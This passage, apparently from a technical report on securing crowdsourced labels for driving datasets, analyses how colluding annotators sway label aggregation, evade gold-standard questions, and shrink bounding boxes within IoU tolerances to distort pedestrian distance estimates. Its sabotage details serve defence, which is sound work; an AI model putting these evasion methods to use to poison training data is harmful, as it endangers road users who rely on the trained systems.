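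Collusion had much less effect on a dataset of 1,000 tweets with 20 labels each, where the changes stayed around 2% or less even with 27% colluders. They were no larger when three colluders labeled up to 700 tweets each, which would give them 9.5% of all labels.

The number of labels per item does not by itself determine how much damage colluders do, so even 20 labels per item may not be enough. In tests by Miao and colleagues, a dataset of product pairs with only three labels per item suffered less than the smile dataset, which has about eight. Telling a real smile from a posed one is hard, so honest workers probably disagreed often, leaving many close votes that colluders could change. For driving data, this suggests that the average number of labels per frame is a poor measure of how well redundancy protects the frames on which honest annotators disagree.

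Tahmasebian and colleagues object to how Miao and colleagues count success. Changing a label doesn't always damage it, since the earlier consensus may have been wrong. If 75% of the labels had been right and the changes had hit right and wrong labels at the same rate, changing 10% of them would spoil 7.5% of all labels and correct 2.5%, so accuracy would fall by five percentage points. The 10% figure measures how much control the two colluders had, and the harm they did could have been much smaller.

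### Colluders who also choose their items

Chen and colleagues' SubPac attack lets colluders choose which items to label. They counted the attack as successful on an item only if it changed the consensus label from correct to wrong, so labels that the attack corrected did not count.

They used four datasets and added five colluders to each, about 3% to 6% of the workers. Each colluder labeled half of the items. The attacker didn't know which rule the requester used to combine answers, so it planned the attack against a substitute rule. The success rates below are averages over two probabilistic substitutes and eight rules the requester might be using. The label shares are calculated from the dataset sizes.

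| Task | Honest labels per item | Colluders' share of workers | Colluders' share of labels | Average success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order of two events in a text | 10 | 6.2% | 20% | 26% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10 | 3.0% | 20% | 41% |
| Sentiment of a tweet | 20 | 5.6% | 11% | 11% |
| Whether two products are the same | 3 | 2.8% | 45% | 55% |

The attackers' share of workers greatly understates their share of the labels. In the product dataset, five of the 181 accounts supplied 45% of the labels. Each labeled about 4,160 pairs, while the average honest worker labeled 142.

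With that many labels, the colluders hardly needed to hide their collusion. Four matching false labels outvote three honest ones, and the colluders had enough labels to do this on 62% of the pairs. The 55% success rate is therefore weak evidence that they fooled the models. It does show how often colluders can succeed when a requester doesn't limit how much one account can label.

The two datasets with ten honest labels per item are more informative. Under majority voting, five colluders can win on an item only if at least three of the ten honest workers are wrong. If honest answers are right 84% of the time and mistakes are independent, that happens on about a fifth of the items. The colluders' success rate on one of these datasets was 41%, about twice as high, which suggests that the extra weight they had gained helped them. But the comparison is rough because real mistakes cluster on hard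 items.

The tweets are the same ones Miao and colleagues used. In their experiment, random assignment kept the changes to around 2% even when colluders supplied 27% of the labels, whereas SubPac's colluders succeeded on 11% of the tweets with 11% of the labels. The two experiments measure success differently and cover different rules, but the gap is consistent with the arithmetic of voting, in which colluders gain more from choosing items than from adding accounts.

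Keeping the combining rule secret didn't help much either. Attacks planned against Dawid-Skene or ZenCrowd carried over well to the other rules.

Chen and colleagues also tested their colluders on gold questions, which are items with known answers. Two colluders each labeled as many items as an average honest worker and then answered ten randomly selected gold questions.

| Task | Colluders' average accuracy on gold questions | Honest workers' average accuracy |
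| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of two events in a text | 75% | 84% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 74% | 84% |
| Sentiment of a tweet | 87% | 80% |
| Whether two products are the same | 91% | 79% |

According to the paper, colluders appear more able than honest workers on average, but this was true on only two of the four datasets. On the other two, they scored about nine points lower, or fewer than one question in ten, which a requester would have trouble distinguishing from bad luck. Accounts that followed the attack by Miao and colleagues scored much lower than honest workers on the same test, so gold questions may still expose colluders who evade detection by Dawid-Skene.

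### What the attacker has to see

In the main experiments on both attacks, the attacker can read the honest workers' answers before submitting false ones. Miao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get these answers by intercepting traffic between the workers and the platform. Such an attack is more likely to come from reviewers and platform staff who can already read the answers, since an ordinary annotator normally can't see other workers' answers.

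Both papers also tested colluders who could see the honest answers on only 30% of the items and labeled no others. In the test by Miao and colleagues, colluders made up 3% of the workers. Their attack still changed more labels than random answers or constant lying did, and on the smile dataset the model rated the colluders as highly reliable. The attack grew stronger as the colluders saw more of the honest answers.

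Chen and colleagues had each colluder label 30% of the items, and the requester combined the answers by weighted majority voting. SubPac's success rate was on average 5.7 times that of the older attack by Miao and colleagues. Partial access limits how much of a dataset an attacker can reach, but it doesn't protect the part the attacker can see. An attacker targeting only cyclists at night would need to see only the answers on those frames.

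For a targeted attack, colluders may not need to see any answers. Tahmasebian and colleagues simulated accounts that knew only their own tasks, lied on a chosen subset of them and answered the rest truthfully. When there were few colluders, these accounts did more damage to their targets than accounts that computed their answers with full knowledge. One probable reason, according to the paper, is that the computed attack gives up some damage to avoid detection, and detection is less of a risk when the lies cover only a few items.

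An annotator can also guess from the image itself, without seeing anyone's answers, where the others will disagree.

### How other rules compare

Those blind, targeted attacks reversed the ranking of the methods. Dawid-Skene and BCC, another model based on confusion matrices, had resisted constant liars well, but they lost the most accuracy on the targeted items. In the main test, the targets made up 20% of the product pairs and 10% of the tweets. The attackers labeled everything else correctly, so a requester who tracked only overall accuracy would generally have seen it rise as more attackers joined.

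The attackers lost some of this advantage when they gave false answers on many more targets, because the models could then detect them. Collecting more answers per item also made the attacks less effective. With only three answers per item, targeted attacks succeeded even when the targets made up a large share of the dataset.

Two of the other methods held up better on the targeted items. LAA-S, a neural network that takes the answers to an item as input and has no explicit reliability score for each worker, did best or nearly best against every attack in the comparison. MV-Soft, a variant of majority voting that penalizes workers for disagreements, had been one of the weaker methods against constant liars. Tahmasebian and colleagues credit it with detecting groups that concentrate on a few items. A simpler explanation for its better result here may be that it stays close to majority voting,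 which gives annotators no extra influence for past good behavior.

Requesters who keep using Dawid-Skene could limit that influence by capping each annotator's estimated accuracy. With a cap of 90%, the single colluder from the earlier example would have a weight of 2.20 and could no longer override two honest annotators with 80% accuracy. Two colluders would still outweigh three such annotators, 4.39 to 4.16.

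*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) doesn't use workers' histories. It considers a single question put to several experts, at most k of whom may collude. The best rule under one common measure of error is a trimmed mean, which discards the k lowest and k highest answers and averages the rest. Its worst-case loss depends on the share of colluders and doesn't shrink when the panel grows.

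Trimming does little for a requester who needs one yes/no label for a cyclist, because removing the same number of votes from both sides never changes which side is ahead. The trimmed mean therefore picks the same winner as majority voting, though it also gives a measure of doubt. With five annotators and one vote removed from each side (k = 1), a vote of four to one becomes three to zero, but a vote of three to two becomes only two to one. The numerical test combined the outputs of image classifiers, so its results are not evidence about human annotators or Dawid-Skene.

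### Methods with proofs

Some researchers have tried to identify adversaries from the answers alone and to prove that their method works. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) describes a method that gives each worker a reputation score and removes those whose labels look like outliers. It assumes an honest majority, so it can tolerate adversaries only up to half of the crowd. On real datasets, this filtering improved several existing ways of combining labels. MV-Soft, which Tahmasebian and colleagues tested, uses one of the paper's penalties.

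The penalty applies only to items on which workers disagree. In the version that Tahmasebian and colleagues describe, each answer gets a penalty of one divided by the number of people who gave it, and a worker's score is their average penalty over all disputed items. If four people say "cyclist" and one says "pedestrian", the one who said "pedestrian" gets a penalty of 1 and the others get 1/4 each. But if three colluders say "pedestrian" and two honest annotators say "cyclist", the honest annotators get 1/2 each and the colluders only 1/3. Miao and colleagues argue, but didn't test, that disguised colluders would escape this kind of filter because they agree with the majority on many items.

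Kleindessner and Awasthi's guarantee allows almost half of the workers to behave in any way, including coordinating perfectly, but each of the other workers must have one fixed accuracy. According to *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020), the guarantee also requires a full or dense table of workers and items, meaning that most workers label most items. Large labeling projects are much sparser. In the product dataset, the average worker labeled 1.7% of the items. With 1,000 annotators and three labels per image, the average annotator would label 0.3% of the images.

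Ma and Olshevsky tried to remove the density requirement. Their method uses the fact that honest workers' accuracies determine how often they agree. If one worker is right 90% of the time and another 80%, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of yes/no items. With a third worker, the three pairwise agreement rates are enough to calculate all three workers' accuracies without knowing any true label.

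Colluders agree with each other more often than independent workers of the same accuracy. Two independent workers who are each right 90% of the time should agree on 82% of items, but two who copy each other agree on all of them. The method estimates each worker's skill separately from comparisons with each partner, then discards the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest, so a few distorted comparisons can't change the result much. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* uses the same kind of pairwise pattern to look for colluders.

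Under random assignment, Ma and Olshevsky can provably tolerate a share of adversaries equal to 1/((2 + ε) ln ln n), where n is the number of workers and ε is a small positive number. This share shrinks extremely slowly as the crowd grows, from about 26% for 1,000 workers to about 16% for ten billion. Since the theorem describes what happens as crowds become very large, neither figure is an exact guarantee for a particular workforce.

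The method did better than its guarantee in experiments. Ma and Olshevsky added artificial adversaries to 17 public datasets and compared their method with majority voting and other published methods. Theirs performed best on all but one dataset, where the honest workers seemed unreliable to begin with. On five of the larger datasets, it was the only method that still worked when around half the workers were corrupted. When no adversaries were added, other methods were more accurate on some datasets. The adversaries followed a range of fixed strategies, some with perfect coordination, but the experiments didn't include the attacks by Miao and colleagues or Chen and colleagues.

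This method needs pairs of annotators who have labeled many of the same items. If 100,000 images each go to three annotators chosen at random from a pool of 1,000, an average pair shares only 0.6 images. The requester would have to assign work so that selected pairs repeatedly get the same items, as Ma and Olshevsky suggest. The method also requires each honest annotator's error rate to be the same on every item, but real annotators' error rates vary. Two careful people who both mistake distant cyclists for pedestrians will agree more often than the formula predicts, and may look like colluders.

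When all three votes on a frame come from colluders, even a perfect estimate of every honest annotator's accuracy can't correct the label. The requester could discard all three labels and pay for new ones, but only after identifying the accounts as colluders from their other work.

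## What do gold-standard questions catch?

Gold questions are good at catching annotators who aren't really looking at the images. They are poor at catching someone who works carefully and occasionally lies, because the usual test measures overall accuracy, and a careful liar can be more accurate than an honest person who gets tired. But gold also gives the requester a few correct labels from outside the crowd, which no worker-quality model has. In theory, a small number of these labels can defeat even a dishonest majority, if the requester uses them for more than deciding which annotators pass.

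### Making, mixing in and scoring gold

Most gold labels come from experts, who label a small set of items. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) repeats a list of requirements for gold sets from Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues (2011). The set should be small, because experts are expensive and because workers are also paid to answer gold questions, which yield no new labels. Workers should rarely or never see the same gold question twice. Each question should have one clear answer, the answers should cover the possible classes evenly, and gold questions should look like ordinary ones. Checco and colleagues point out that keeping the set small conflicts with the other requirements.

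An unclear picture makes a bad gold question. If experts split evenly over whether a distant figure is a cyclist, the requester can't tell from a wrong answer whether the annotator looked properly. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, make the same argument about people who compare chatbot answers. They use a trained model to shortlist the items with the most certain answers, and suggest that experts then filter the shortlist. But this leaves out disputed images, so the gold questions don't test annotators on the images where colluders win most easily.

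Gold questions also have to be hard to recognize. Liu, Cai and colleagues tested this with 90 annotators on Prolific, a site for recruiting paid study participants. They compared gold questions that looked like ordinary ones with gold questions that contained an instruction, such as to select the first option. Annotators who got all the gold questions right did better on the ordinary questions than those who missed at least one, and the gap was wider when the gold questions looked ordinary.

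An even spread of answers across the gold questions helps catch spammers who give every item the same label. If 90% of the objects in a dataset are cars and the gold set has the same mix, someone who clicks "car" on everything gets 90% of the gold right, the same as an honest annotator with a 10% error rate. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey, reports a study in which a uniform distribution of gold questions gave the best worker precision. Scoring each class separately would also expose this spammer. *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011) describes a worker who was right on 99.9% of the items in one class and under 1% of those in another, as happens when someone gives nearly the same answer every time.

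The default settings on the labeling platform Figure Eight, formerly CrowdFlower, gave new workers a quiz of ten gold questions, then included one gold question in each page of ten questions. To count as trusted, workers had to answer at least four gold questions and get 70% of them right.

Each gold question takes the place of an ordinary item, so using too many wastes work and using too few leaves the requester guessing about the worker. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, calculated the best compromise for numerical estimates such as prices. In their simplest model, each worker has a constant bias plus random noise, and the requester uses only gold to estimate the bias. The error in the combined answers is then proportional to

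(1/r) × (1 + 1/k)

where k is the number of gold questions per worker and r is the number of workers per ordinary item. Raising k improves the second factor but lowers r. The best k is roughly the square root of the number of items each worker answers: 9 for a worker who answers 100 items, and 99 for one who answers 10,000.

Requesters need far less gold if they combine it with a worker-quality model. With 10,000 items and 10,000 workers who each give 100 answers, the calculation then gives only one gold question per worker. But colluders can mislead such a model, and the calculation is for workers who are biased or noisy, not dishonest, so neither rule can be used to work out how much gold it takes to stop a saboteur.

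### What a pass mark can tell apart

If an annotator flips 5% of labels at random and gets the rest right, the chance of exactly j errors on ten gold questions is C(10, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(10 − j), where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions out of ten. Summing this for j from 3 to 10 gives about a 1.2% chance of three or more errors. For an honest annotator who gets 10% of labels wrong, that chance is 7%.

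| Errors in ten that lead to removal | Saboteur who flips 5% | Honest annotator with 10% error | Random guesser on yes/no questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 or more | 0.1% | 1.3% | 83% |
| 3 or more | 1.2% | 7.0% | 95% |
| 2 or more | 8.6% | 26% | 99% |
| 1 or more | 40% | 65% | 99.9% |

A pass mark of 70% (first row) removes most random guessers and almost no honest annotators, which is the purpose of the test. Raising the mark to catch the saboteur removes honest annotators before the saboteur.

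Adding gold questions doesn't fix this. With 100 questions and removal at nine or more errors, the honest annotator fails 68% of the time and the saboteur 6%, because the longer test measures overall accuracy more precisely and the saboteur is more accurate overall.

A more realistic saboteur also makes honest mistakes. Someone who gets 10% of labels wrong by accident and flips 5% of the rest has an error rate of 14.5%. To catch 80% of such saboteurs while wrongly removing only 5% of honest annotators, a requester would need about 300 gold questions per annotator. If one item in ten is a gold question, each annotator would have to label 3,000 items first. These figures also depend on all honest annotators having the same 10% error rate, but in practice their rates differ by more than the 4.5 points between an honest annotator and a saboteur in this example.

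An annotator who knows the pass mark can flip some labels and still probably pass. If the pass mark is 70%, an otherwise perfect annotator who flips 20% of labels has a 12% chance of failing a test of ten questions. On a test of 100 questions, the chance falls to 0.6%, because the score is very likely to be close to 80%.

Liu, Cai and colleagues analyze a related problem, in which annotators want a bonus for passing but would rather not work hard. If annotators' effort were fixed, the variance of the test result would shrink exponentially with the number of gold questions, n. But as the test becomes more precise, annotators can lower their effort toward the pass mark, so the variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. They recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred. They model lazy annotators, but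 a saboteur who wants to keep the job has the same reason to aim just above the pass mark.

### Lies that miss the gold set

Gold questions cannot catch a saboteur who falsifies only the labels for cyclists at night if the gold set contains no cyclists at night, whatever the pass mark or length of the test. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) advises requesters who use gold as a qualification test to cover the different kinds of question in the task. The advice is meant for measuring competence, but it matters even more for detecting annotators who falsify only certain kinds of label.

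Choosing gold frames at random does little to protect a rare class. If cyclists at night appear in 0.5% of frames, 100 random gold frames have a 39% chance of including at least one. If one is included, the saboteur makes a single error in 100 and still passes easily. Colluders can even outscore honest workers on random gold, as they did in some of Chen and colleagues' tests.

The requester can do better by adding ten gold frames of night-time cyclists and scoring them separately. Suppose honest annotators get 10% of these frames wrong, and a saboteur makes the same mistakes but also flips a fifth of the labels they would otherwise get right. The saboteur's error rate on this class is then 28%. A rule that removes anyone with three or more errors on the ten frames catches this saboteur 56% of the time and wrongly removes an honest annotator 7% of the time. It always catches a saboteur who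 flips every correct label in this class.

The pass mark for a hard class has to reflect how hard the class is. If honest annotators get 30% of night-time cyclists wrong, the same mark would remove 62% of those annotators. To set the right mark, the requester needs to know how well annotators of proven honesty label those frames.

The chance of catching a saboteur who lies sparingly depends on how much of the targeted class is gold. If one in twenty of the night-time cyclists that an annotator sees is a hidden gold frame, an annotator who falsifies ten of them has a 60% chance of falsifying no gold frames. With 40 falsified frames, the chance falls to 13%. Putting more of the gold in a class therefore roughly limits how many labels an annotator can falsify there before hitting a gold frame. But the requester has to guess which class the saboteur will target. A list of dangerous mistakes would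 probably include missed cyclists but might not include people under umbrellas, the trigger in the attack by Zhao and colleagues.

### Workers who compare notes

Checco and colleagues show that a group of workers can often tell gold questions from ordinary items, because gold sets are small and the platform keeps reusing them. They first described the problem in *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018). Everything so far has assumed that annotators can't tell the two apart.

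Their example is a job with 2,000 ordinary items and 100 gold questions, run with Figure Eight's default settings. Three workers answer each ordinary item, and each worker does at most nine pages after the quiz. The job then needs at least 75 workers, who together answer about 1,417 gold questions. An average gold question appears about 14 times, compared with three times for an ordinary item. A single worker sees each question only once and can't notice the repetition, but workers who pool what they have seen can tell which questions appear most often. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) also mentions workers flagging repeated questions from small gold pools.

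Checco and colleagues tested the idea on the logs of two real jobs in which workers classified sentences from political texts. The first log had 29,594 answers from 336 workers, and 12.4% of its 2,700 questions were gold. The second had 76,183 answers from 230 workers, and 4.3% of its 13,371 questions were gold. The researchers simulated the collusion by replaying the logs as if every worker shared information, worked only on questions that were probably gold, and answered at random any gold question they failed to recognize.

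On the first log, average accuracy on gold questions stayed above the 70% pass mark in every setting, including those with fewer gold questions or fewer answers per item. In the more favorable of these settings, workers needed only about a fifth of their original time once enough of the job was done. On the second log, accuracy fell by 4% and workers saved about half their time. The results suggest that a fully colluding workforce could skip much of the work and keep its good standing, although an average above the pass mark doesn't mean that every worker passed.

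Smaller groups of colluders learn much less. Checco and colleagues didn't simulate them, but they argue that if all workers do equal amounts of work and join at random times, M colluders among N workers can learn by the end of the job at most what a fully colluding workforce would know after a fraction M/N of it. With 10% of the workers colluding, the time saved on the first log would be negligible. A few colluders in a large, anonymous crowd are therefore a minor threat to gold questions, but a small vendor team whose members all talk to each other is much closer to the full collusion that was simulated.

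The simulated workers only wanted to save time. A saboteur who does the work but falsifies a few chosen frames has a different aim, and needs to know only whether those frames are gold. The study did not test this kind of attack.

### What workers did when they knew which questions were gold

Checco and colleagues also ran a live experiment in which 244 workers from 46 countries decided whether customer reviews of shoes or garments mentioned a problem with size or fit. Each page had five questions, one of them gold. One group worked as usual, while a second saw a mark on every gold question. The last group saw unreliable marks, with a confident mark on a third of the gold questions, a doubtful mark on another third and no mark on the rest.

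Workers who saw every gold question marked averaged 87.3% accuracy per page, compared with 79.4% in the ordinary group, and took about as long. They spent more time on the marked questions but didn't neglect the others. Unreliable marks made no measurable difference. Checco and colleagues suggest that knowing which questions were tests may have relieved stress, though they call the reasons uncertain.

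The paper reports a gain on the unmarked questions after the first three pages, from 64% to 92%, but this figure deserves caution. The three conditions together collected about 1,500 answers, or roughly six per worker, so most workers can't have got past page three. Those who did may have been unusually motivated. The requester had also openly given the marks to people who had come to do honest work, so the experiment is weak evidence of how saboteurs would use the same knowledge.

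### Countermeasures

Enlarging the gold set helped most in the tests, because colluders could not reliably recognize gold questions until more of the job was done. But Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the crowd work. Collecting more answers per ordinary item should also make gold questions stand out less, but it had only a limited effect.

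The researchers also tried always serving the gold question that workers had seen least often, instead of picking one at random. This changed accuracy by less than 2.5% and the time spent by only seconds, and neither difference was statistically significant. Showing the gold questions equally often doesn't help much if they still appear far more often than ordinary ones.

According to their theoretical model, having fewer workers who each serve longer would help, because the platform would give fewer entry quizzes and each gold question would come up less often. Long-serving workers also tend to improve with practice. Other suggestions remain untested, such as looking for workers who answer ordinary questions much faster than gold questions. This could penalize honest people who are quick, or who take extra care when they recognize a test.

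Programmatic gold, a method Oleson and colleagues published in 2011, is meant to reduce the cost of making gold questions. As Checco and colleagues describe it, software generates new gold questions semi-automatically from a small number of handmade ones. Annotators can still recognize questions as related if they differ only in small details, but a steady supply of really different ones would be close to ideal. For driving images, the software might mirror or crop a frame that an expert has labeled. Someone would need to check the copies, since mirroring a street reverses the license plates. Frames from a driving simulator come with exact labels, but annotators might recognize them at a glance.

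### A few honest checks against a dishonest majority

Requesters usually use gold questions to judge workers one at a time, but gold questions are more powerful when used to decide which group of workers to believe. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves that a requester who personally checks a limited number of items can select good data even when most workers are adversaries who coordinate and know how the honest workers behave.

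In their setting, workers rate items that other workers have already produced. For a driving dataset, an item could be a finished label, such as a box marked "cyclist", with a quality of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The theorem uses these quantities:

- n is the number of workers. In the simplest version, it is also the number of items.
- α is the fraction of workers who are reliable. It can be less than one half.
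- β is the fraction of items the requester wants to keep, such as the best 80%.
- ε is the loss of quality the requester will accept.
- k is the number of items each worker rates, and k₀ is the number the requester rates.

The theorem says that with at least 99% probability, the requester can find βn items whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best βn, as long as

k ≥ C₁ / (β α³ ε⁴)

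k₀ ≥ C₂ × log(1/(αβε)) / (β ε²)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that the theorem doesn't specify. If 80% of the labels are right, β is 0.8 and ε is 0.05, then at most 5% of the selected labels are wrong.

Neither formula contains n. Reliable workers roughly agree on which items are good, so they form one large group containing a fraction α of the workforce. At most 1/α separate groups of that size can exist. If 40% of the workers are reliable, there can be at most two such groups, however large the workforce is. The requester must then determine which group to trust.

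When two groups of annotators disagree, the requester can find out which group is wrong by rating a random sample of items. If the groups disagree on 20% of the items, the chance that a random sample of 30 includes no disputed items is about 0.1%, and a correct label on one disputed item shows which group is wrong. As in an opinion poll, the sample size needed depends on the precision required and hardly at all on the total number of items.

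Gold-standard questions are necessary when reliable workers are in the minority, because no rule based on votes alone can guarantee correct labels once half the workers are unreliable. Adversaries could, for instance, copy the honest workers' behavior exactly but apply it to a shuffled list of items. The requester would then need a label from outside the crowd to tell the two groups apart.

Finding the groups is the harder part, because two workers rarely rate any of the same items. The method draws up a list of the best items for each worker. It chooses lists that fit the ratings and together follow a few shared patterns. Each list can contain at most a fraction β of the items, so spammers can't gain influence by rating half the dataset highly. The requester then rates some items personally, compares the lists with those ratings, averages the lists that fit best and converts the average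 into a final selection.

The theorem makes several assumptions that real projects may not meet. Reliable workers must make their mistakes independently, so a badly written instruction that misleads all of them would violate this assumption. Their ratings must also rise roughly in line with the requester's, although some workers may be harsher than others. The requester has to assign items at random and supply a value for α.

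The biggest practical obstacle is the number of items each worker must rate. With α = 0.4, β = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and both constants set to 1 for illustration, the requester would check about 780 items, but each worker would rate 312,500. Halving ε multiplies the workers' load by 16. This load is independent of n only when there are as many workers as items. In the general version, it grows with the ratio of items to workers, so each item in this example still needs 312,500 ratings. Ordinary labeling projects collect three or five. Steinhardt and colleagues say that their bound on the workers' load is probably not the best possible, whereas the requester's share of the work is close to the minimum. The theorem shows that a requester can overcome a dishonest majority in principle, but it does not provide a practical procedure for a labeling project.

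It also protects average quality, which a narrowly targeted attack barely changes. If the groups disagree only on the 0.5% of items that show night-time cyclists, a random sample of 30 has an 86% chance of missing every disputed item. Setting ε to 0.005 would guard against this, but it would raise the factor 1/ε² in the requester's share to 40,000 and the factor 1/ε⁴ in the workers' share to 1.6 billion. Finding the disputed items and sending them to an expert, as in *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, would take far less work.

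### Fixed, fresh and targeted gold

Steinhardt and colleagues have the requester rate items after all workers have finished, so that adversaries can't react to the requester's choices. Requesters who use gold questions could do the same by having an expert label a sample of the ordinary items that workers have already answered. Nobody could recognize or leak the gold questions while workers were answering, because the requester wouldn't have chosen them yet.

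To compare costs in the 2,000-item job, suppose the requester wants to test about 1,417 answers in total and an expert label costs four times as much as a worker's answer, which is close to the ratio Checco and colleagues use.

| | Fixed gold set | Fresh gold, shown three times each | Expert checks after the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert labels | 100 | 473 | 473 |
| Workers who answer each one | About 14 | 3 | 3 |
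| Paid answers that add no new labels | 1,417 | 1,417 | 0 |
| Total cost, in worker answers | About 1,820 | About 3,310 | About 1,890 |
| Can stop a bad worker at the start | Yes | Yes | No |

Fresh gold questions avoid the repeats that give a fixed set away, but they cost nearly twice as much. Checking answers after the work is done costs about the same as using a fixed set, because the requester needed those answers anyway, but spammers can do a lot of damage before anyone checks. A short entry quiz from a fixed set, followed by later checks, would address both problems, and it wouldn't matter much if the quiz leaked.

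Some requesters renew their gold questions by promoting ordinary items to gold. Google's *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, a patent document, describes choosing gold items based on workers' responses and accuracy, and retiring items that are old or too subjective. This is inexpensive, but colluders could exploit it. If several colluders have good scores and agree on a false label, that label might become gold, and honest annotators would then lose points for answering correctly. An expert should confirm each promoted item before the requester uses it to score workers.

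Targeting works with either kind of gold, and for a rare class it can take very little work. If 10 of the 2,000 items show a cyclist at night, an expert can check all ten. Finding them is harder, because a search of the finished labels will miss any cyclist that an annotator deleted or relabeled. The search has to use something the annotators didn't produce, such as a model's draft labels from before they started.

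## How far can an annotator move a bounding box unnoticed?

If a requester accepts every box whose IoU with the correct one is at least 0.7, an annotator can cut 30% off the height of a pedestrian's box and still pass. The requester can't demand an exact match, because two honest annotators will often choose the same class but almost never place all four edges of a box on the same pixels. Any check therefore has to allow for some difference, and a dishonest annotator can deliberately use all of it.

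*Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024) sorts the differences between annotators into five types: loose boundaries, wrong classes, missed objects, extra objects, and disagreements about whether to draw one box or several. Voting on classes deals only with wrong classes. Loose boundaries and missed objects are probably the easiest errors for an attacker to introduce unnoticed, because honest annotators routinely make both.

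### How much honest annotators disagree

Agreement between annotators depends heavily on the object. For *TargetFinder* (2026), three people redrew boxes around buttons and other widgets on computer screens, and their boxes averaged an IoU of 0.892 with the main annotator's. In *ChildGaze* (2026), two annotators reached the same average on children's faces but only 0.661 on their left hands and 0.689 on their right hands. Across all body parts, about 15% of matched pairs of boxes had an IoU below 0.5, so even a check with that lenient threshold would have rejected honest work.

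Agreement between boxes in driving data falls in a similar range. For *LATTE* (2019), a tool for labeling laser scans, an expert drew new boxes for scenes from KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. The new boxes had an average IoU of 0.86 with KITTI's own. In one illustrated example, boxes from different people looked very similar but had IoUs between 0.781 and 0.938.

Boxes in three dimensions can be much further off. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 m in the datasets it examined, including the public Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes. A laser scanner records different objects at slightly different moments, so a fast car may have moved between when it was scanned and the time its label refers to. If an attacker shifted the boxes of fast cars by a meter along their direction of travel, the shift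 would be hard to distinguish from this ordinary error.

Saeeda and colleagues list vague guidelines as a cause of variation between annotators. Boxes around cyclists are a good example. *BMD-45* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of images from traffic cameras in Bengaluru, includes the rider in the box, whereas an older Indian driving dataset usually boxes only the bicycle. An annotator who boxes only the bicycle makes the cyclist look much shorter, and can claim to have misunderstood the instructions if questioned.

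Test scores are a poor way to detect a few bad boxes. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst used 5,000 images from LVIS, a large object-detection dataset, that had two independent sets of labels. They scored one set against the other, much as they would a model's predictions. From this they estimate that contradictory labels limit the achievable score to between 62.6 and 67.5 out of 100, and the best models were already near the top of that range. The limit reflects disagreements about classes and missing objects as well as loose boxes.

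### What fits inside the tolerance

Published thresholds vary, partly because they serve different purposes. *TargetFinder* counts two boxes as the same object at an IoU of 0.5, and Sharma and colleagues use 0.6. *Rapid Object Annotation* (2024) calls a box high quality at 0.7 and describes that choice as arbitrary. Labeling vendors may set stricter limits in their contracts, but a limit of 0.9 would reject a large share of honest annotators' boxes if those annotators agree no better than the ones above.

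Suppose the correct box is 100 by 100 pixels and an annotator draws a 90 by 90 box inside it. The boxes share 8,100 of 10,000 square pixels, so the IoU is 0.81 and the smaller box passes a check at 0.7. Some driver-assistance systems estimate an object's distance from the height of its box, since an object twice as far away looks half as tall. A box 10% too short makes the estimated distance 11% too long (100/90 ≈ 1.11), so a pedestrian 30 m away seems to be about 33 m away.

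An attacker who cares only about distance can get more of it by leaving the width unchanged, because all the lost area then comes from the height.

| Lowest IoU the requester accepts | Distance error if height and width shrink equally | Distance error if only the height shrinks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 5% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 12% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 100% |

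The table's figures are calculated for distances computed directly from a false label. A trained model's error also depends on how many of its training labels are false. An attacker could also shift the box without resizing it. A box 100 pixels wide can move 17 pixels sideways before its IoU drops below 0.7.

Small boxes make it hard to tighten the threshold. If an honest annotator places each edge of a 20-pixel box one pixel too far in, the result is 18 by 18 and the IoU is 0.81, the same as for the 90-pixel box above. A requester who wants to accept one-pixel errors on distant pedestrians therefore needs a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. The same threshold lets an annotator move every edge of a nearby pedestrian's box by five pixels. Setting the tolerance in pixels, or by object size, would avoid this.

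Human reviewers are unlikely to catch the box shifts that a loose IoU threshold lets through. *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error* (2022) cites experiments in which crowd workers checking boxes accepted some with an IoU below 0.5. In *ShrinkBox* (2025), Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues found it difficult to see that a car's box had lost 34% of its area, a change that shifted the distance estimate by almost 8 m.

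Gold questions don't help either if the requester scores them by IoU with the same tolerance. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier release from the Bengaluru project that hid five gold images in every set of 15. At that rate, an annotator who falsifies boxes on ten randomly chosen images has only a 2% chance of avoiding every gold image. But if a box counts as correct at an IoU of 0.7 or higher, a shrunken box with an IoU of 0.81 passes every gold check.

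IoU also doesn't measure the direction of an error. A box that is 10% too short scores about the same as one that is 10% too tall. Because an attacker makes only one of these mistakes, while honest annotators tend to make both, comparing average box heights for each class would show the attacker's steady bias.

### From several boxes to one

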